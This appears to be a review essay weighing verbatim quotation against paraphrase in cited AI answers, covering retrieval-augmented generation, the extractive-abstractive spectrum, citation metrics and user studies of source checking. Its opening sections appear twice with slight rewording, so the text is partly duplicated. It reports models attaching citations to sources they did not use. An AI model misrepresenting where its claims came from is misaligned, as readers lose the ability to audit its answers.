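# Verbatim quotation and paraphrase in AI answers: usefulness against ease of checking

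## What a quotation, a paraphrase and a citation each promise

An AI system that answers a question from documents can quote them verbatim, copying their exact words and marking them as copied, or paraphrase them, restating the information in other words. Either way, it usually adds a citation that shows the reader where to look the information up. The choice between quotation and paraphrase affects the answer's usefulness, meaning how well it meets the reader's need, and its auditability, meaning how easily and reliably someone other than the writer can check it against its sources. Quotations are quick to check, but they are often long and leave out the conclusion the reader wanted. A paraphrase can be shorter and more relevant, but any rewording can change the meaning.

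### Answering from retrieved passages

Most systems of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages from a collection of documents and supplies them to a language model that writes the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Before any question arrives, the system splits the documents into chunks and builds an index of them. When a question arrives, a retriever scores the chunks against it, by shared words or by comparing numerical representations of meaning, and a second program often reorders the best candidates. The system then adds the top-ranked chunks to the model's prompt beside the question. In newer "agentic" versions, the model itself determines whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

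When a source is split into chunks of fixed length, a chunk can end mid-thought, so the model may quote a sentence without receiving the one that qualifies it. Some systems also summarise the passages before passing them to the model, so it no longer has the source's own words to copy.

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard citation in answer engines such as Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot as a number or label that links to a document but gives little hint of the evidence in it. This can leave the reader with a lot of text to check. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini model answer questions with ordinary citations to whole sources, and each sentence came with an average of 2,153 tokens of cited text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Their own method first picks short spans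 of source text, some as small as a phrase, and then writes each sentence from them. It reduced the average to between 48 and 65 tokens and cut the effort of fact-checking by more than half.

Few people will read two thousand tokens to check one sentence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) points to an experiment in which participants rarely clicked on source links. ChatGPT and NotebookLM, Google's tool for questioning a set of documents, both link statements to source files, but *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) notes that the user still has to decide whether the cited context supports the statement.

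### Five points between copying and free writing

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) places cited answers on a line. At the extractive end, an answer consists of pieces copied from the source, like a page of search results. At the abstractive end, the model writes in new words. The paper identifies five points on the line and defines each by the logical relation between a unit of the answer (*u*), usually a sentence, and the set of spans it cites (*Q*). *Q* ⇒ *u* means that if everything in *Q* is true, *u* must be true. *Q* ⇔ *u* means that, in addition, if *u* is true, everything in *Q* must be true.

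- An extractive output is the span itself, shown as a snippet. Here *u* simply equals the one span it cites.
- A quoted answer works exact quotations into a response, with a few connecting words for fluency. *Q* ⇔ *u*, and every cited span appears inside *u* in quotation marks.
- A paraphrased answer keeps the equivalence, *Q* ⇔ *u*, and gives up the copying. The sentence carries all the information in the cited spans and nothing more.
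- An entailed answer only has to follow from the spans: *Q* ⇒ *u*. It can leave things out or draw a conclusion from several spans together, but it cannot add a claim.
- An abstractive answer can add claims with no citation behind them. The relation *Q* ⇒ *u* has to hold only for the claims that do have one.

This idea of paraphrase is stricter than the everyday one. Under these definitions, a two-line version of a page contains entailed statements at best, because it leaves out most of the page. The definitions grew out of an earlier framework by Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, which counts a rewording as a valid paraphrase if it preserves the passage's truth conditions, the circumstances under which the passage would be true. The same paper cautions that logical relations hold only approximately in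 natural language. This means that a proof can't settle whether "may" and "could" are equivalent, for example.

### One sentence written five ways

Suppose a report on hospital safety (invented for this purpose) contains the following line, with a hedge, a number and a named population:

> A nap before the shift may cut medication errors by 15% among night nurses in Norwegian hospitals.

A reader asks an AI whether naps help nurses make fewer mistakes.

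| Point | The answer | What a checker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | A nap before the shift may cut medication errors by 15% among night nurses in Norwegian hospitals. | Read the snippet in its place in the report, then work out the answer to the question unaided. |
| Quoted | According to the report, "a nap before the shift may cut medication errors by 15% among night nurses in Norwegian hospitals". | Search the report for the quoted string, read the text around it, and check the few words outside the quotation marks. |
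| Paraphrased | For nurses who work nights in Norway's hospitals, a short sleep before work could lower the number of medication mistakes by 15%. | Match the two sentences element by element in both directions, looking for anything lost and anything new. |
| Entailed | Possibly: a nap before the shift may reduce medication errors among some hospital nurses. | Decide whether this must be true if the report's sentence is true. |
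| Abstractive | A nap before the shift may reduce medication errors among some hospital nurses, because rested nurses read labels more carefully. | Separate the claim that has support from the one that has none, check the first, and look elsewhere for evidence of the second. |

The paraphrase "the number of medication mistakes" is only one interpretation of the report's "errors". It refers to a count, but "errors" might be a rate per dose given. A checker who doesn't think of rates will accept the paraphrase.

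The entailed version can leave out the number because a claim of some reduction is weaker than a claim of 15%. Other omissions make the claim stronger. Dropping "may" turns a possibility into a finding. Dropping the detail that the nurses were Norwegian and worked nights makes the sentence read as a claim about nurses in general, which is why the entailed version needs the word "some". A checker therefore has to work out whether each omission weakens or strengthens the claim.

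*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short letter from 1980 reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. By September 2026, other works had cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations it examined mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients.

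Quotation marks give only limited protection against this. All the formulas above relate the answer to the cited *span*, so whoever picks the span decides what the answer has to match. An AI could write that naps "cut medication errors by 15%" among nurses, and every quoted word would be in the report, even though the answer left out the hedge and the restriction to Norwegians. Worledge and colleagues' definition requires that a quotation not misrepresent its original context, but comparing strings cannot enforce that requirement.

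### The four steps of checking

Checking a cited sentence takes four steps: find the passage, compare the wording, read the context, and judge whether the passage supports the claim. Exact quotation simplifies the second step because a program can quickly test whether the quoted string occurs in the source, whereas someone checking a paraphrase has to weigh "could" against "may" and "mistakes" against "errors". The program does need a rule for trivial differences such as capitalization. The quotation in the table starts with a lowercase "a" where the report has a capital, so a strict comparison would reject it. The same search also locates the passage, so the first step takes almost no extra effort for anyone who has the full text.

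Comparing a quotation with its source also requires no knowledge of the subject, so even someone outside the field can confirm that the quotation is genuine. Verifying a citation can require more expertise than peer reviewers have. The 12 reviewers whom Fang and colleagues interviewed checked citations only selectively, partly because they lacked time and expertise. One estimated that 90% of citations can't be verified by someone outside the field.

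Reading the context still takes as much work as before. If the line about naps appeared in the report's introduction, under the words "We set out to test the following hypothesis", and the trial then found no difference, the quotation would pass the string comparison but mislead everyone who relied on it. Worledge and colleagues found a real case in which the system had quoted a multiple-choice option as if it were a fact.

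They also write that a user checking a quotation only needs to make sure it isn't out of context. That is right for a purely quoted answer, where the sentence makes no claim beyond the quotation. I expect few real answers to stay that pure, and most readers wouldn't want them to.

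## What a quotation, a paraphrase and a citation each promise

An AI system that answers a question from documents can quote them verbatim, copying their exact words and marking them as copied, or paraphrase them, restating the same information in other words. Either way, it usually adds a citation, which shows the reader where to look the matter up. The choice between quotation and paraphrase affects the answer's usefulness, meaning how well it meets the reader's need, and its auditability, meaning how easily and reliably someone other than the writer can check it against its sources. Quotations are quick to check, but they are often long and often don't reach the conclusion the reader wanted. A paraphrase can be shorter and more relevant, but any restatement can change the meaning.

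### Answering from retrieved passages

Most systems of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages from a collection of documents and gives them to a language model, which then writes the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Before anyone asks a question, the system splits the documents into chunks and indexes them. When a question arrives, a retriever scores the chunks against it, by shared words or by comparing numerical representations of meaning, and a second program often reorders the highest-scoring chunks. The system then adds the top chunks to the model's prompt, beside the question. In newer "agentic" versions, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

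A chunk of fixed length can break off mid-thought, so the model may never receive the sentence that qualifies the one it quotes. Some systems also summarise the passages before passing them to the model, which leaves it only the summary's wording to copy.

In answer engines such as Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, the standard citation is a number or label that links to a document but gives little hint of what evidence the document holds (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Attribution Gradients*). Checking such a citation can take a lot of reading. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini model answer questions with ordinary citations to whole sources, and each sentence came with an average of 2,153 tokens of cited text (a token is a word or part of one). Their own method first picks short spans of source text, some as small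 as a phrase, and then writes each sentence from them. This reduced the average to between 48 and 65 tokens. Across their experiments, the shorter citations cut the effort of fact-checking by more than half.

Few people will read two thousand tokens to check one sentence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which participants rarely clicked on source links. ChatGPT and NotebookLM (Google's tool for asking questions about a set of documents) link statements to source files. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) notes that even with these links, the user still has to decide whether the cited context supports the statement.

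### Five points between copying and free writing

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) places cited answers on a line from extractive, where the answer consists of pieces copied from the source, like a page of search results, to abstractive, where the model writes in new words. It defines five points on the line by the logical relation between a unit of the answer *u* (usually a sentence) and the set of spans it cites, *Q*. Here *Q* ⇒ *u* means that if everything in *Q* is true, *u* must be true as well, and *Q* ⇔ *u* means that each implies the other.

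- An extractive output is the span itself, shown as a snippet. Here *u* simply equals the one span it cites.
- A quoted answer works exact quotations into a response, with a few connecting words for fluency. *Q* ⇔ *u*, and every cited span appears inside *u* in quotation marks.
- A paraphrased answer keeps the equivalence, *Q* ⇔ *u*, and gives up the copying. The sentence carries all the information in the cited spans and nothing more.
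- An entailed answer only has to follow from the spans: *Q* ⇒ *u*. It can leave things out or draw a conclusion from several spans together, but it cannot add a claim.
- An abstractive answer can add claims with no citation behind them. The relation *Q* ⇒ *u* has to hold only for the claims that do have one.

This is a stricter idea of paraphrase than the everyday one. By these definitions, a two-line "paraphrase" of a page consists of entailed statements at best, because it leaves out most of the page. The definitions build on an earlier framework by Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023). In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, they count a rewording as a valid paraphrase if it preserves the passage's truth conditions, the circumstances under which the passage would be true. They also caution that logical relations hold only approximately in natural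 language. For example, no proof will settle whether "may" and "could" are equivalent.

### One sentence written five ways

Suppose a report on hospital safety (an invented one) contains the following line, with a hedge, a number and a named population:

> A nap before the shift may cut medication errors by 15% among night nurses in Norwegian hospitals.

A reader asks an AI whether naps help nurses make fewer mistakes.

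| Point | The answer | What a checker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | A nap before the shift may cut medication errors by 15% among night nurses in Norwegian hospitals. | Read the snippet in its place in the report, then work out the answer to the question unaided. |
| Quoted | According to the report, "a nap before the shift may cut medication errors by 15% among night nurses in Norwegian hospitals". | Search the report for the quoted string, read the text around it, and check the few words outside the quotation marks. |
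| Paraphrased | For nurses who work nights in Norway's hospitals, a short sleep before work could lower the number of medication mistakes by 15%. | Match the two sentences element by element in both directions, looking for anything lost and anything new. |
| Entailed | Possibly: a nap before the shift may reduce medication errors among some hospital nurses. | Decide whether this must be true if the report's sentence is true. |
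| Abstractive | A nap before the shift may reduce medication errors among some hospital nurses, because rested nurses read labels more carefully. | Separate the claim that has support from the one that has none, check the first, and look elsewhere for evidence of the second. |

Rewording "errors" as "the number of medication mistakes" involves a choice, because the new phrase means a count, while the report's "errors" might be a rate per dose given. A checker who doesn't think of rates will accept the paraphrase.

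The entailed version leaves out the number but is still supported, because a claim of some reduction is weaker than a claim of 15%. Other omissions make the claim stronger. Leaving out "may" turns a possibility into a finding. Leaving out that the nurses were Norwegian and worked nights makes the sentence read as a claim about nurses in general, which is why the entailed version needs the word "some". A checker therefore has to work out whether each omission weakens or strengthens the claim.

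*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history of a short medical letter from 1980. The letter reported that addiction was rare among patients who received narcotics in hospital and had no history of addiction. By September 2026 it had more than 1,700 citations, many of them in support of the claim that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citing works acknowledged that the finding covered only hospital patients.

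Quotation marks give less protection against this than one might expect. All the formulas above relate the answer to the cited *span*, so whoever picks the span decides what the answer has to match. An AI could write that naps "cut medication errors by 15%" among nurses, and every quoted word would be in the report, even though the AI had left out the hedge and the mention of Norwegians. Worledge and colleagues' definition of a quotation requires that it not misrepresent its original context, but comparing strings cannot enforce that requirement.

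### The four steps of checking

Checking a cited sentence takes four steps: finding the passage, comparing the wording, reading the context, and judging whether the passage supports the claim. Exact quotation helps most with comparing the wording. A checker has to weigh a paraphrase's "could" against "may" and "mistakes" against "errors", whereas a program can instantly check whether a quotation occurs in the source. The program does need a rule for trivial differences, because a strict comparison would reject the quotation in the table, which starts with a small "a" where the report has a capital. The same search also locates the passage, so anyone who has the full text can find it with almost no extra effort.

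A string comparison also requires no knowledge of the subject, so even people outside the field can confirm that a quotation is genuine, whereas checking a citation can require expertise. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 peer reviewers, researchers who vet other people's papers before publication, and found that they checked citations only selectively, partly because they lacked time and expertise. One reviewer estimated that 90% of citations cannot be verified by someone outside the field.

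Reading the context takes as much work as before. If the line about naps appeared in the report's introduction, under the words "We set out to test the following hypothesis", and the trial then found no difference, the quotation would pass the string comparison but mislead everyone who relied on it. Worledge and colleagues found a real case in which their system had quoted an option from a multiple-choice question as if it were a fact.

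They also write that the user who checks a quotation only needs to make sure that it isn't out of context. That is right when the answer makes no claim beyond the quotation. When the answer uses the quotation to support another claim, the user also needs to check that the claim follows from it. For example, an answer could say "Hospitals should schedule naps" and then quote the report's sentence exactly and in context, but the recommendation wouldn't follow from a possible 15% reduction in one country.

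The field's standard test for this last judgement comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A passage *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary listener would agree to "According to *P*, *s*". One of the paper's examples is a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The passage supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, but it doesn't give his age, so the checker has to do the subtraction. If the AI's sentence is only "he was 25 years old", the checker must first work out from the conversation who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to.

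### What the measures count

Researchers who score cited answers rely mainly on two proportions. Citation precision is the share of citations that support at least one claim in the sentence they accompany. Citation coverage is the share of sentences whose citations support every claim in them. Suppose an AI writes two sentences about naps. The first is the entailed statement from the table, with citations to the report and to an irrelevant page about lorry drivers. In the second, the AI writes that naps cost hospitals nothing and cites the report, which contains nothing about costs. Precision is 33%, because one of the three citations supports its sentence, and coverage is 50%, because one of the two sentences is fully supported.

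Both measures go back to Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, who call coverage "citation recall". They use two measures because a response that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision. Their rule for precision is stricter than the one above, which comes from Worledge and colleagues. For example, a response might say that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, with a single citation to a page about heart health only. Its precision would be 100% under the looser rule but zero under the stricter one, because Liu and colleagues credit a partly supporting citation only when the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Precision figures from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

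Neither proportion measures the effort of checking, so Worledge and colleagues measured time to verify, the time a person takes to decide whether a sentence's citations fully support it. They divided each person's times by that person's average on quoted answers so that slow readers would not distort the result. A value of 2 means that checking took twice as long as it did for a quotation. They measured usefulness by asking people to rate perceived utility on a three-point scale, according to whether the answer addressed the question, was concise and had a suitable style. In their experiment, utility rose and checking slowed as answers moved from quotation towards free writing. The raters often could not tell whether an answer was correct, so a high utility score is not evidence that the answer is true.

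Faithfulness means agreement between an output and its source, whether or not the source is right, so it isn't evidence of truth. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a text dates the founding of Google to 2001, and a model that answers 1998 is correct about the world but unfaithful to the text. A checker can judge faithfulness from the answer and the source alone but, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out, needs some outside authority to judge truth.

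In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the model used the document to produce the statement. A model may know from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answer from memory, and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. The page supports the claim, but the citation misrepresents where the claim came from. Up to 57% of citations in their experiment were of this kind. A related case is the post-hoc citation, where the system looks up a source after the answer is complete. Readers can check whether a source agrees with a claim, but they cannot tell from the answer whether the model relied on that source.

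If the Norwegian trial was a poor one, a flawless quotation from the report may be false even though it is faithful in both senses. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of sources to other measures. Worledge and colleagues also set it aside, and assume that the pages they retrieved through Google are reasonably trustworthy and up to date.

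## What readers gain and lose as answers move away from the source's words

The fullest evidence on this trade-off comes from an experiment by Worledge and colleagues. They asked people to rate answers at each of the five points, from raw snippets to free writing, and timed how long they took to check the citations.

### One set of quotations, rewritten

The 480 questions came from four sets. The first contained queries that people had typed into Google, and the second contained similar queries that began with "Explain to a third-grader". The third contained multi-step questions that required facts from several sources, such as who somebody's paternal grandfather was. The fourth contained consumers' medical questions. The multi-step and medical sets came with their own source passages. For the first two sets, the system searched the top 50 Google results and kept the ten most relevant snippets,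 each about 1,000 characters long.

OpenAI's GPT-4 then answered each question with word-for-word quotations from the snippets. It wrote each answer ten times, and the researchers kept the attempt with the fewest words outside quotation marks. Quotations made up 82% of the words in the answers they kept. To produce the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions, GPT-4 rewrote the quoted answer without seeing the snippets again. All the versions start from the same evidence, so differences in their ratings come from the wording and from whatever GPT-4 cut or added.

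The researchers also tested two systems that work differently. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources, and Google's Vertex service then looked for supporting passages. The other was the version of Google's Gemini available to the public in August and September 2024.

Thirty-one trained workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated the answers. They first read each whole answer without its citations and scored its utility from 1 to 3. Then they checked it sentence by sentence, with the cited passages highlighted beside it. For each sentence, a timer ran until they had decided whether the citations supported everything in it. They then marked which citations supported at least part of the sentence. No worker checked two versions of the answer to the same question, because already knowing the sources would have made the second check faster.

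The workers were told that they could trust every quotation to be word-for-word, so the recorded times don't include confirming the quotations. A reader would need longer unless software had already confirmed them. The highlighting, by contrast, made paraphrases easier to check, because it spared everyone the search for the passage, which is harder when the answer is a paraphrase.

### Where the headline figures come from

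As answers moved from quotation towards abstraction, perceived usefulness rose by up to 200%, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50% and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. Each figure compares systems far apart on that range, and rewording accounts for only part of the difference.

| System | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences fully supported |
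|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76% |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 3.14 | 43% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 17% |

The last column is derived from the researchers' counts of unsupported sentences. Full support fell by only about five percentage points between quoted and entailed answers. The 50% drop comes from GPT-4 with Vertex, which looked for its citations after writing. Gemini did much worse (15% counting only sentences that need a citation), yet the workers found its answers about as useful as the entailed ones. This is the most worrying result in the experiment, because a reader who judged Gemini by how helpful it seemed would have had no warning that its answers were poorly supported.

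Unsupported sentences were also easier to notice in quoted answers, where 68% had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In entailed answers, 67% had a citation that supported part of the sentence. To find the unsupported part, the reader has to open each citation and compare it with the sentence.

The threefold checking time also comes from GPT-4 with Vertex, whose cited sentences averaged more than three citations each. More citations mean more reading, but they don't fully explain the longer checking time. Gemini gave only one citation per sentence, and its sentences still took longer to check than those of the quoted answers and their three rewrites.

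The comparison between quoted and paraphrased answers comes closest to isolating the effect of wording, because the two are meant to give the same information and are about equally long. Checking a paraphrased sentence took over 40% longer than checking a quoted one. Paraphrased sentences also had about 12% more citations, so rewording may not explain all of the extra time. Citation errors don't seem to be the cause, because checking times still rose as answers moved away from the source's words when the researchers counted only fully supported sentences.

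The 200% rise in utility is hard to reconcile with a scale from 1 to 3, where the average can rise that much only if every answer goes from the lowest score to the highest. Perhaps the researchers rescaled the ratings, or meant that the ratings roughly doubled. Either way, most of the gain probably came before any rewriting, when 57 words of well-chosen quotation replaced raw snippets that averaged 236 words per question. In samples from the four sets, between 69% and 81% of quoted answers already had the top rating. If those samples are typical, the average quoted answer scored at least 2.4, and rewriting could have raised that average by at most about a quarter.

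### Why some quoted answers fell short

The researchers read the quoted answers that missed the top rating and sorted them by type of fault. An answer could have more than one.

| Question set | Answers below the top rating | Too long | Premises without a conclusion | Unsuitable style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 40 of 131 | 37.5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Third-grader | 39 of 141 | 43.6% | 7.7% | 71.8% |
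| Multi-step | 40 of 153 | 62.5% | 52.5% | 0% |
| Medical | 25 of 129 | 80% | 8% | 0% |

Answers in every set were often too long. When asked how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the system joined nine quotations, including instructions for pricking a finger and putting a drop of blood on a test strip. The entailed version answered the same question in four sentences. Paraphrasing doesn't solve the problem, because a paraphrase by definition keeps all the information. Paraphrased answers were slightly longer than quoted ones.

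Missing conclusions were mostly a problem for multi-step questions. One of these asks whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. The quoted answer gives four facts in four quotations:

- *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* is an Argentine film directed by Enrique Dawi.
- Dawi was an Argentine director.
- *Joy Division* is a British, German and Hungarian film directed by Reg Traviss.
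- Traviss is a British director.

Neither the quoted answer nor the paraphrased one contains the word "no". The paraphrase also changes the description of Dawi from an Argentine director to a man known for his "contributions to Argentine cinema", which doesn't state his nationality. The entailed answer begins with "No" and gives both nationalities in one sentence.

That sentence is correct and is what the reader wanted, but its citations don't fully support it, a flaw the researchers don't mention. It cites three of the four quotations and leaves out the one that gives Dawi's nationality. Someone who checks those three learns that the film was Argentine but has to assume that its director was too.

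Style was the main fault in the answers for third-graders, since few web pages are written for eight-year-olds. For a question about the hierarchy of the Episcopal Church, the quotations included the words "synodical" and "bicameral". The entailed version is easier for a child to understand, describing the church as "like a big team" whose members "work together to make sure everyone agrees". But it is less accurate, because the quotation cited for that last claim mentions only an "emphasis on shared authority", and people can share authority while disagreeing.

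Some faults had little to do with quotation itself. In a quarter of the low-rated web-search answers, the system's snippets contained the answer, but it quoted something else. When asked who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, it quoted a sentence about the role that called the actress only "she", although the same snippet included her name, Elaine Stritch.

When a quoted answer missed the top utility rating, the paraphrased version received it 65% of the time and the entailed version 90% of the time. Part of this improvement is probably chance, because answers picked for their low scores tend to score higher when rated again.

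The rating scale also put quotation at a disadvantage. Only concise answers could get the top score, so long answers lost marks by definition. The workers rated utility before they saw any citations, so being easy to check didn't raise an answer's score, and an answer didn't have to be true to score well. A lawyer or doctor, who is held responsible for mistakes, might well have ranked the same answers differently.

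### Checking a sentence and checking an answer

Time to verify is measured per sentence, but entailed answers have far fewer sentences than quoted ones. The researchers counted 776 sentences in the entailed answers, about 56% of the 1,381 in the quoted answers.

Suppose a quoted sentence takes ten seconds to check, so a hundred take 1,000 seconds. The corresponding 56 entailed sentences could take almost 18 seconds each, nearly 80% longer, before their total was higher. Paraphrasing hardly reduces the number of sentences to check. There are 93 paraphrased sentences for every 100 quoted ones, and at 14 seconds each they take about 1,300 seconds, 30% more than the quotations. For GPT-4 with Vertex, the threefold difference per sentence shrinks to roughly twofold per answer.

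In an appendix, Worledge and colleagues also report how long whole answers took to check. Paraphrased answers took longer than quoted ones. Entailed and abstractive answers took about as long as quoted answers or longer, depending on the question set, so their brevity made up for some or all of the extra work per sentence. These results are noisier than the main ones and may understate how long the freer answers take to check, because the researchers could include only answers in which every sentence had a citation, and those may have been the easiest to support.

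Which of the two measures matters depends on the reader's task. Someone confirming a single figure checks one sentence, and a quotation is clearly faster for that. An editor who has to approve the whole text may lose little or no time with an entailed answer. Neither measure includes the time it takes to work out an answer that the quotations only imply, which is a few seconds for the two films but could be longer than the checking itself for nine quotations about blood sugar.

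### Which form for which setting

Worledge and colleagues recommend staying closer to the source's words for some kinds of work than for others. They favour snippets or quotations where mistakes have serious consequences and the sources are already well written, such as when lawyers look for relevant documents or doctors read patient histories. These readers are experts who will draw their own conclusions. For brainstorming and creative writing, where accuracy matters little, the researchers recommend abstractive answers.

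The difficult cases are those where mistakes have serious consequences and the source's wording doesn't suit the reader, such as explaining a medical record to a patient. For these the researchers suggest paraphrased or entailed answers, though they concede that no kind of answer is both useful enough and easy enough to check. In their results, entailed answers did better than paraphrased ones in most such cases. Paraphrasing made answers to medical and multi-step questions slower to check and did not change their utility. It helped with the third-grader questions, where the difficulty was vocabulary.

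They also propose using quotations for the most important claims in an answer and freer writing for the rest. They didn't test this, but the table of faults gives some reason to expect it to work. If an answer lacks only a conclusion, one more sentence can complete it without changing the quotations. For example, "No, Dawi was Argentine and Traviss is British", followed by the two supporting quotations, would have been short, complete and quick to check.

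These results all come from 2024 systems. Newer models may well attach better citations, which would narrow the gap in coverage. There is less reason to expect a change in the time people need to compare two wordings, since that depends more on the people than on the model. The 2026 experiments described below don't settle whether the results still hold, because they varied the evidence or checking aids people had, not the wording of the answer.

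### How many readers check

The workers in this experiment were paid to check every sentence, but ordinary readers check much less. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of the answers, but didn't mention the references to them. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor. Twelve students are a small sample, but larger experiments have had broadly similar results.

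Ding, Facciani and colleagues, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, and others saw random links taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. On average, even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%, and checking meant only moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but the experiment can't show whether they checked because they were already suspicious or became suspicious because of what they saw.

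People apparently vary a great deal in how often they check sources. In the experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 189 of 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened one every time they could. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites other studies in which people often didn't open clickable sources.

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 researchers use AI tools for work they had already planned. The participants thought aloud for half an hour and didn't know that the study was about checking. Most of their decisions about whether to check depended on whether it seemed worth the effort. Several put off checking until they came to write the information into a paper, which Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out may never happen. When summarising papers they already knew, participants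 checked selectively, usually because something clashed with what they remembered. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, although they were least able to notice mistakes in those.

One participant became suspicious of a summary because it didn't sound like the paper's authors, and so went back to the original. But the AI's rewording often made claims hard to find when participants searched the source. One pasted "mind perception theory" into the search box of a paper and found nothing, then removed the word "theory" and found the passage. Others' searches failed because the tool had rephrased the idea or because they couldn't remember its exact words. The workers in Worledge and colleagues' study didn't have this problem because of the highlighting, so checking a paraphrase may be harder than that study found.

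### Better detection or only more confidence

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes research on sources: access to them may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when the support is weak. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found both effects in the same people. Participants answered difficult two-choice questions after seeing a response from Theta, a fictional assistant that was sometimes wrong. When Theta gave only a wrong answer, 78.2% of participants repeated it, compared with 68.2% when it included links to sources. Yet with links, participants' average confidence in their own answers to these questions rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. More of them were right, but those who were still wrong can't have had much reason to be more confident.

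Adding a fluent explanation undid most of the benefit of showing sources. When Theta's wrong answer came with both sources and an explanation, 76.9% of participants repeated it. This is worrying for AI answers in general, which nearly always include some explanation.

Opening the sources helped, but when Theta was wrong, most participants who did so still gave the wrong answer. They were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources and didn't click on them. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on each question. Because participants chose whether to click, some of the difference may reflect how careful they already were. The links led to whole web pages, so the study doesn't show whether a short passage would have worked better.

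Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people tables of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the entries were wrong, and participants had to mark each one as correct or incorrect. A third of the participants had the full article, a third had verbatim copies of the three paragraphs that best matched the entry, and a third had an explanation written by another AI.

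| | Full article | Copied paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's entries (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

People caught far fewer errors with an AI explanation than with the source's own text, although overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. If exactly 30% of the entries were wrong, the averages imply that people caught about 40% of the wrong entries with an AI explanation, about 74% with the full article and about 81% with copied paragraphs. The people with an AI explanation still did well overall because they accepted nearly everything and most entries were correct. They were no less confident in their judgements than the other groups.

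People took over a quarter less time per judgement with the copied paragraphs than with the full article, with no clear loss of accuracy. However, the paragraphs made them somewhat too suspicious, so they rejected correct entries more often. For entries that summarised several parts of an article, such as its main finding, the full text may still be better, although its advantage wasn't statistically significant.

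The experiment favours copied text in some ways. Irons and colleagues instructed the explaining AI to justify each entry, right or wrong, so it was closer to an advocate than to a neutral checker. Many of the errors were also blatant, such as a study moved from Scotland to Canada, which is easier to notice than a missing "may". The researchers also excluded data from people who hadn't opened the evidence, so the results apply only to the minority of readers who do.

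These experiments suggest that copied passages improve error detection, but only for people who read them, while sources and citations raise confidence more widely. This is indirect evidence for quoting within the answer. Worledge and colleagues say they didn't test whether citations help people notice a model's mistakes, and Irons and colleagues put the copied text beside the AI's claim rather than inside it.

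Displays that make checking easier have had mixed effects. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches the claims in an AI's answer with evidence from scholarly papers. People trusted the AI less when they used the interface, but they didn't rely on the AI significantly less, and their confidence stayed about the same.

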